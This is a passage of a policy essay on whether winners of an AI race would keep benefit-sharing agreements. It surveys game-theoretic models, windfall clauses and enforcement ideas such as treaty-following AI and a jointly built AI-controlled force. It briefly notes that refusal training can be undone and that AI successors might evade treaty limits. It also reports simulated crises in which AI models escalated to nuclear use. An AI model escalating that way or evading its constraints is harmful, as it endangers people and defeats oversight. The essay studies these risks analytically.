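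Patell and Guest describe a simple version, a switch that would cut the power to a country's main military data centres if that country launched a first strike. They compare it to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. In a sharing agreement, the trigger could be a missed payment, which would be easier to detect than a surprise attack.

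Automatic punishment works only if it rarely punishes a party that has kept its word. Suppose a leader with logarithmic utility faces a 7.5% chance of ruin if it breaks the agreement. With no false alarms, the largest share it will honour is 50%. If complying also carries a 1% chance of ruin from a false alarm, that share falls to about 45%, and at a 5% chance it falls to about 22%. At 7.5%, ruin is as likely if the leader complies as if it breaks the agreement, so it has no reason to share anything.

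AI systems could also refuse to help with a breach. *Mind The Gap* (2026) describes a proposal by Maas and Olasunkanmi for treaty-following AI, which would consider whether its instructions violated a particular treaty before acting, and refuse if they did. This would make a breach harder to carry out as well as more costly.

But nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's inner workings can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse. The laggard would need evidence that every powerful system it knew about would obey the treaty, and that the leader had no secret ones. A system that obeyed the treaty might still help invent weapons that worked without the system's help, or train a successor that ignored the treaty. Each generation of AI could refuse to build a successor that lacked the same restriction,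 but this might make mistakes in the original design permanent.

As the leader's advantage grows, all of this becomes harder to check, because the laggard has less reason to be confident that it understands the leader's AI or would find a hidden replacement.

Making threats more believable could also be dangerous. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises between AI models. Two copies of Claude, the pair that most consistently carried out their threats, used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also had high credibility and used nuclear weapons on the sixth turn, but their game lasted 40 turns. This is thin evidence about systems designed to enforce a treaty, since these models were playing to win a crisis, but it suggests that rivals should test how automatic systems respond to each other as well as to a breach.

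### A jointly built enforcer

Forethought also proposes that the United States and China could build an independent military force, controlled by AI systems and strong enough to deter either country from breaking the agreement. Of all the proposals, this is the closest to enforcement by a court with police, because the punishment wouldn't depend on whether the laggard was still willing or able to strike.

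The force might not have to be stronger than the leader. To sustain an even split, it would need a 7.5% chance of ruining the leader after a breach if the leader has logarithmic utility, or a 50% chance if the leader has linear utility. Both sides would have to keep supplying the force with chips, weapons and research so that it kept up as the leader grew. A leader could weaken it by withholding those supplies, so the agreement would have to treat a missed contribution as a breach while the force was still strong enough to respond.

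The historical problem with the idea of a world police force is that anyone who captured it could rule the world. Forethought thinks that AI could make capture much less of a threat, because the rivals would design the systems controlling the force together and could in principle make them easy to inspect and hard to tamper with. This requires a lot of trust in a new technology. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't built in a hidden way to take control, and both would have to be sure that the systems would do what their designers intended.

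Rivals have the most reason to build an enforcer before either is ahead, but the AI systems needed to run it may not be good enough yet. Once they are, one rival may be far enough ahead to refuse to build it.

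## Sharing agreements in models of AI races

Nobody has built an enforcer of that kind, so it matters whether AI rivals could keep a sharing agreement without one. Published models of AI races suggest they sometimes could while the race is on. The models give much less reason to expect the winner to share afterwards, and in some the winner pays only because the modellers assume it will.

### Sharing discoveries to prevent a race

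*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies two states racing to develop transformative AI, a breakthrough that would change the strategic situation between them. It proposes a pact in which the laggard gives up the race and the leader shares some of its other discoveries.

One state starts ahead by a certain number of discoveries, which is the gap between them. Each period then has four steps:

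1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. If the discovery is transformative AI, the race is over. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take.
4. If the race isn't over, the state that is ahead decides how much of its knowledge to share.

Every ordinary discovery brings a steady benefit forever. If only one state has the discovery, it gets the whole benefit, and if both have it, they split the benefit equally. In every period after the race, the winner also receives a bonus and the loser suffers a penalty.

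Under the pact, the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. The laggard does no research. If either side breaks the pact, sharing ends for good and the laggard is free to race again. The leader gains because it is certain to win and no longer has to worry about the laggard's accidents. The laggard gets technology that the leader has already tested, without paying for the research.

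The pact can fail if the leader's advantage is too small or too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The table's chances of winning are illustrative and calculated from the numbers in that example.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning an open race | Who would break the pact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 35% | The laggard |
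| 2 discoveries | 24% | Neither |
| 3 discoveries | 17% | The leader |

When the gap is one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up, and when it is three, the leader is confident enough to race without a pact. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep racing, but not so valuable that nobody would ever stop. If ordinary discoveries are worth less, a large gap does not keep the race going, because a laggard far enough behind either accepts the pact or drops out without one.

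Higher stakes can make the pact easier to keep. In the example above, losing the race lowers a rival's payoff by 4 per period. If it lowered the payoff by only 1, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would never share because it would have so little to fear from losing.

### Fear of a race and hope of insurance

A farmer with a good harvest helps a neighbour because the farmer may need help later. The leader in Stafford and Trager's model also worries about falling behind, but it shares to prevent that. As long as both sides keep the pact, the laggard never overtakes the leader, so the leader gets nothing in return except the laggard's restraint.

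The pact therefore stops working as soon as the leader wins, because the leader doesn't share its final discovery and the players have no more decisions to make. The laggard has also given up its 24% chance of winning, so the pact guarantees that it suffers the loss insurance is supposed to cover.

The laggard receives something in advance. In the example, transformative AI arrives after 10 discoveries on average, and the leader shares an older discovery after each of the first nine. In an illustrative calculation, those nine are worth about 4.05 per period to the laggard, slightly more than the 4 per period that it loses if the leader wins. This works a bit like an insurance payout made before the accident. The winner doesn't have to keep any promise, because it can't make the laggard forget what it has learned. But the next discovery has a 10% chance of ending the race, in which case the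 laggard gets nothing. Transformative AI might also make the older technology worthless, though Stafford and Trager assume it doesn't.

Paying the laggard in money can be harder to sustain than sharing technology. The laggard falls further behind while it isn't doing research, so the leader has less and less reason to pay. If the laggard would eventually drop out of the race, the leader can then stop paying. A laggard that expects this will start racing sooner, and a leader that expects that will stop paying even earlier, so the deal unravels from the end. This is most likely when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far away. When discoveries are slow, payments may last long enough to satisfy the laggard, and in some cases money works when sharing technology doesn't.

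Stafford and Trager also looked at what happens if one side can cheat in secret. If the laggard can hide its research, the pact sometimes fails, but it can hold if accidents are very harmful or transformative AI is a long way off. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two sides can agree that the leader will share one discovery at fixed intervals. The leader then can't avoid sharing by claiming to have been unlucky. But if it really has been unlucky, it may have nothing to share, and the pact fails even though nobody cheated.

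Their historical example is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only stopped the weapons from spreading. Other countries, some of them capable of building a bomb within a decade, insisted on something in return. The historian Dane Swango rejects the idea that the treaty was such a bargain, and notes that the United States also shared nuclear technology with some countries that hadn't joined.

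The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is encouraging because the nuclear powers kept sharing after they had the bomb. But they still faced the threat behind the bargain, which was that other countries could build nuclear weapons too. A 2004 United Nations report estimated that at least 40 countries could do so at fairly short notice. An AI laggard might have no such threat left after losing. The reactors and expertise that the nuclear powers shared were also much less than a fixed fraction of everything they gained from being nuclear powers.

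### Windfall clauses

A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to give away much of any extremely large profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies how such a promise would affect safety by adding it to a 2016 model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

In that model, each firm chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. If the firm wins, s is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a loser, where e measures how much the loser minds a rival winning.

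Suppose that all the firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next firm by Δ. To overtake, the second firm has to be less safe than the leader by Δ. It would then expect s − Δ from winning, compared with (1 − e)s from losing, so it stays behind as long as:

s ≤ Δ ÷ e

With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without tempting the second firm to overtake. At that level, the race has a 60% chance of ending in disaster.

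Suppose that the firms promise to give half of the winnings to good causes, and that each firm values a donated dollar at 70 cents. A safe victory is worth 0.85 to the winner and 0.6 to the loser, so the difference between winning and losing falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The second firm has less reason to cut corners, and the leader can raise its safety to 0.68. In this illustration, the winner's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.58 and the loser's from 0.20 to 0.41. The winner gains despite giving away half of the prize because the race is much more likely to end safely.

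In their main example, Bova and colleagues consider two firms that don't yet know their capabilities. By their formula, the chance of disaster is about 23% without a clause. Promising to donate everything removes that chance, and both firms prefer this to an ordinary race if they value a donated dollar at 60 cents or more. With five firms, the chance of disaster is about 45%, and the firms would accept the clause if they valued a donated dollar at about 33 cents or more.

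These gains don't depend on risk aversion, because the firms in the model care only about their average payoff. So even a company with no use for insurance might sign a sharing agreement to make the race safer.

### If the winner can refuse

Bova and colleagues assume that the winner keeps its promise. They acknowledge that a company with enormous profits might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, but say that firms have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit because they have so much to gain. However, firms have this incentive before the race, and the winner doesn't decide whether to pay until the race is over.

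They do check whether a firm would want to leave the agreement halfway through if it learned that it was ahead. It usually wouldn't, because a disaster would still be possible. They conclude that early promises are credible, but this shows only that firms would keep the agreement until somebody wins.

After a safe victory, the danger is over. In the example with half of the winnings pledged, the winner gets 0.85 if it pays and 1 if it doesn't, so it will pay only if refusing carries a direct penalty of at least 0.15. If there is no penalty, the other firms know that the winner won't pay, and the leader's safety goes back to 0.4.

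The winner may still keep a promise to share a smaller amount. The two firms in the illustrative table are the same as before, but the winner now pays the loser directly, and each firm values its rival's money half as much as its own.

| Share the winner would honour | Leader's safety level | Winner's expected payoff | Loser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
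| 10% | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 33% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Sharing therefore still makes the race safer and both firms better off, but only to the extent that they expect the winner to pay. Small shares achieve much less here than they did as insurance, because a guaranteed 5% barely changes the temptation to cut corners. Firms would need a penalty worth about 0.17 to sustain the one-third share that removes the risk of disaster in this example.

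Firms still have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. But the danger gives the winner no reason to pay, because the winner has already survived it. The argument for pledging everything is sound only if the winner values the causes as much as its own profits or faces a very large penalty.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has the same limitation. In its model, splitting the prize equally removes the incentive to rush, because the firm that comes second gets as much as the winner. A treaty creates the split by redistributing the profits afterwards, and the model assumes that the treaty works.

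The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* raises a different objection to windfall clauses, that they leave the causes of inequality in place and try to correct the result. It argues for spreading the gains earlier. This would also help with enforcement, since a winner can't refuse to hand over what the others already have. But rivals who receive a share during the race can use it to compete.

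### Benefit-sharing as a bargaining tool

States could also offer a share of the gains in exchange for cooperation on AI governance. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen (2024) suggests that the United States could reward countries that join a coalition for safe AI development. It could also compensate rivals for stopping risky projects, which would secure its lead and give it time to work on safety. The benefits might include money, monitored access to advanced models, military protection or a say in important decisions.

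Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which makes the recipient significantly stronger. He doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to give up advanced AI. China could worry that the United States would break the agreement later and leave it with little in return.

He lists several ways to make American promises more credible, and they help with different parts of the problem:

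- **A record of keeping promises** gives the United States something to lose, provided that it still wants other countries to trust it.
- **International inspections and mutual checks** help other countries notice a breach, but don't punish it.
- **Small, reversible steps** let China pause its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it can start again if the United States stops sharing. This is the same threat that holds Stafford and Trager's pact together.
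- **A treaty ratified by Congress** makes a breach more awkward at home, but gives China no court that could force the United States to pay.
- **Penalties agreed in advance**, such as sanctions or the loss of assets in escrow, make a breach directly costly.

Justen admits that all of these might fail if AI made the United States so powerful that it could break its promises with little or no penalty. He leaves that problem open, although the laggard would need the promise most in that case. Other countries might also refuse to sign if they merely believed that the United States could become that powerful.

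Another difficulty is that the leader has most reason to withhold the benefits that the laggard could rely on most. The United States could safely offer China access to a model on U.S. servers, but this would give China little assurance because the United States could cut off access at any time. Giving China a copy of the model would be much harder to reverse, but Justen counts that as power-sharing because it would strengthen China.

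Offering benefits could also encourage the race it is meant to prevent. Justen points out that countries expecting a reward for slowing down may speed up first to bargain for more. In Stafford and Trager's model, laggards have a reason to do so, since one that is too far behind may be offered nothing.

Later proposals often use benefits to influence the countries that receive them. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) says that some analysts want to make access conditional on adopting common rules. This gives the recipient a reason to keep its side of the bargain, but it does nothing to stop the leader from breaking its own. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* warns that using benefits strategically could concentrate power further in the United States and China, which would leave other countries even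 less able to insist on their share.

### Does any recent model let the winner refuse?

Several models from 2025 and 2026 examine whether a leader would keep an agreement, but most focus on agreements to slow down during the race.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh show that a leader close to the limit of what is safe may slow down, let its rival catch up and then continue alongside it at a safe pace. It does this only if it expects the rival to slow down too. In one example, waiting for a rival that will race regardless is worth 0.3396 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets from racing immediately. If safety research is far behind, the leader doesn't wait. Waiting protects both the leader and its rival from disaster, so the leader doesn't need to be repaid.

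*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) sets out conditions under which both the leader and the follower would keep an agreement to restrain AI development. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restraint is worth 60 to a country, a race is worth 40, and secretly pushing ahead without being caught in time is worth 100. Cheating risks losing 20 for a chance to gain 40, so the country keeps the agreement only if its rival has at least a two-thirds chance of catching it in time. If monitoring reduces either country's payoff by more than 20, that country would rather race. The rival must also prefer restarting the race to letting the cheater pull ahead, and it can't threaten to restart the race if it has already lost.

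Without such a threat, restraint may not last. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that AI labs wouldn't keep a voluntary pledge to limit their research to a common level, because each would gain by speeding up again.

In other models, the size of the prize is fixed. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a frontrunner decides whether to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. The more a country would lose by coming second, the worse a catastrophe has to be before the frontrunner prefers the moratorium. A guaranteed share for the loser would reduce that loss, making a moratorium more attractive, but the model doesn't include the winner's decision whether to hand it over.

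*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more pessimistic about promises, arguing that no realistic commitment could change what states prefer to do when their survival is at stake. It still argues that the United States and China would be better off cooperating, because a race to superintelligence could lead to war or a loss of control. If this is right, fear of the race is a stronger basis for an agreement than any promise about what happens after it.

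Patell and Guest's model is the closest to the insurance problem, since its minimum penalty for breaking a promise of restraint is a participation constraint for the winner. They also consider a leader whose intentions may change. If the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from a broken promise, it will attack early unless it thinks the chance that the leader's intentions change is at most 10%. A rival would have the same doubt about a sharing agreement that has to outlast several governments.

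| Model | What the leader gives up | Why it keeps the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stafford and Trager | Older discoveries | The laggard would race again |
| Bova and colleagues | Part or all of its winnings | By assumption |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Half of the prize | By assumption |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed, and sometimes its lead | It fears a disaster |
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | Speed | The other country would race again |
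| Patell and Guest | The use of its advantage against rivals | A direct penalty |

No AI race model from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine risk-averse rivals, a guaranteed share due after the race, and a winner that is free to refuse to pay it. Models in which the winnings are shared assume that the winner pays, and the ones that let the leader refuse are about restraint.
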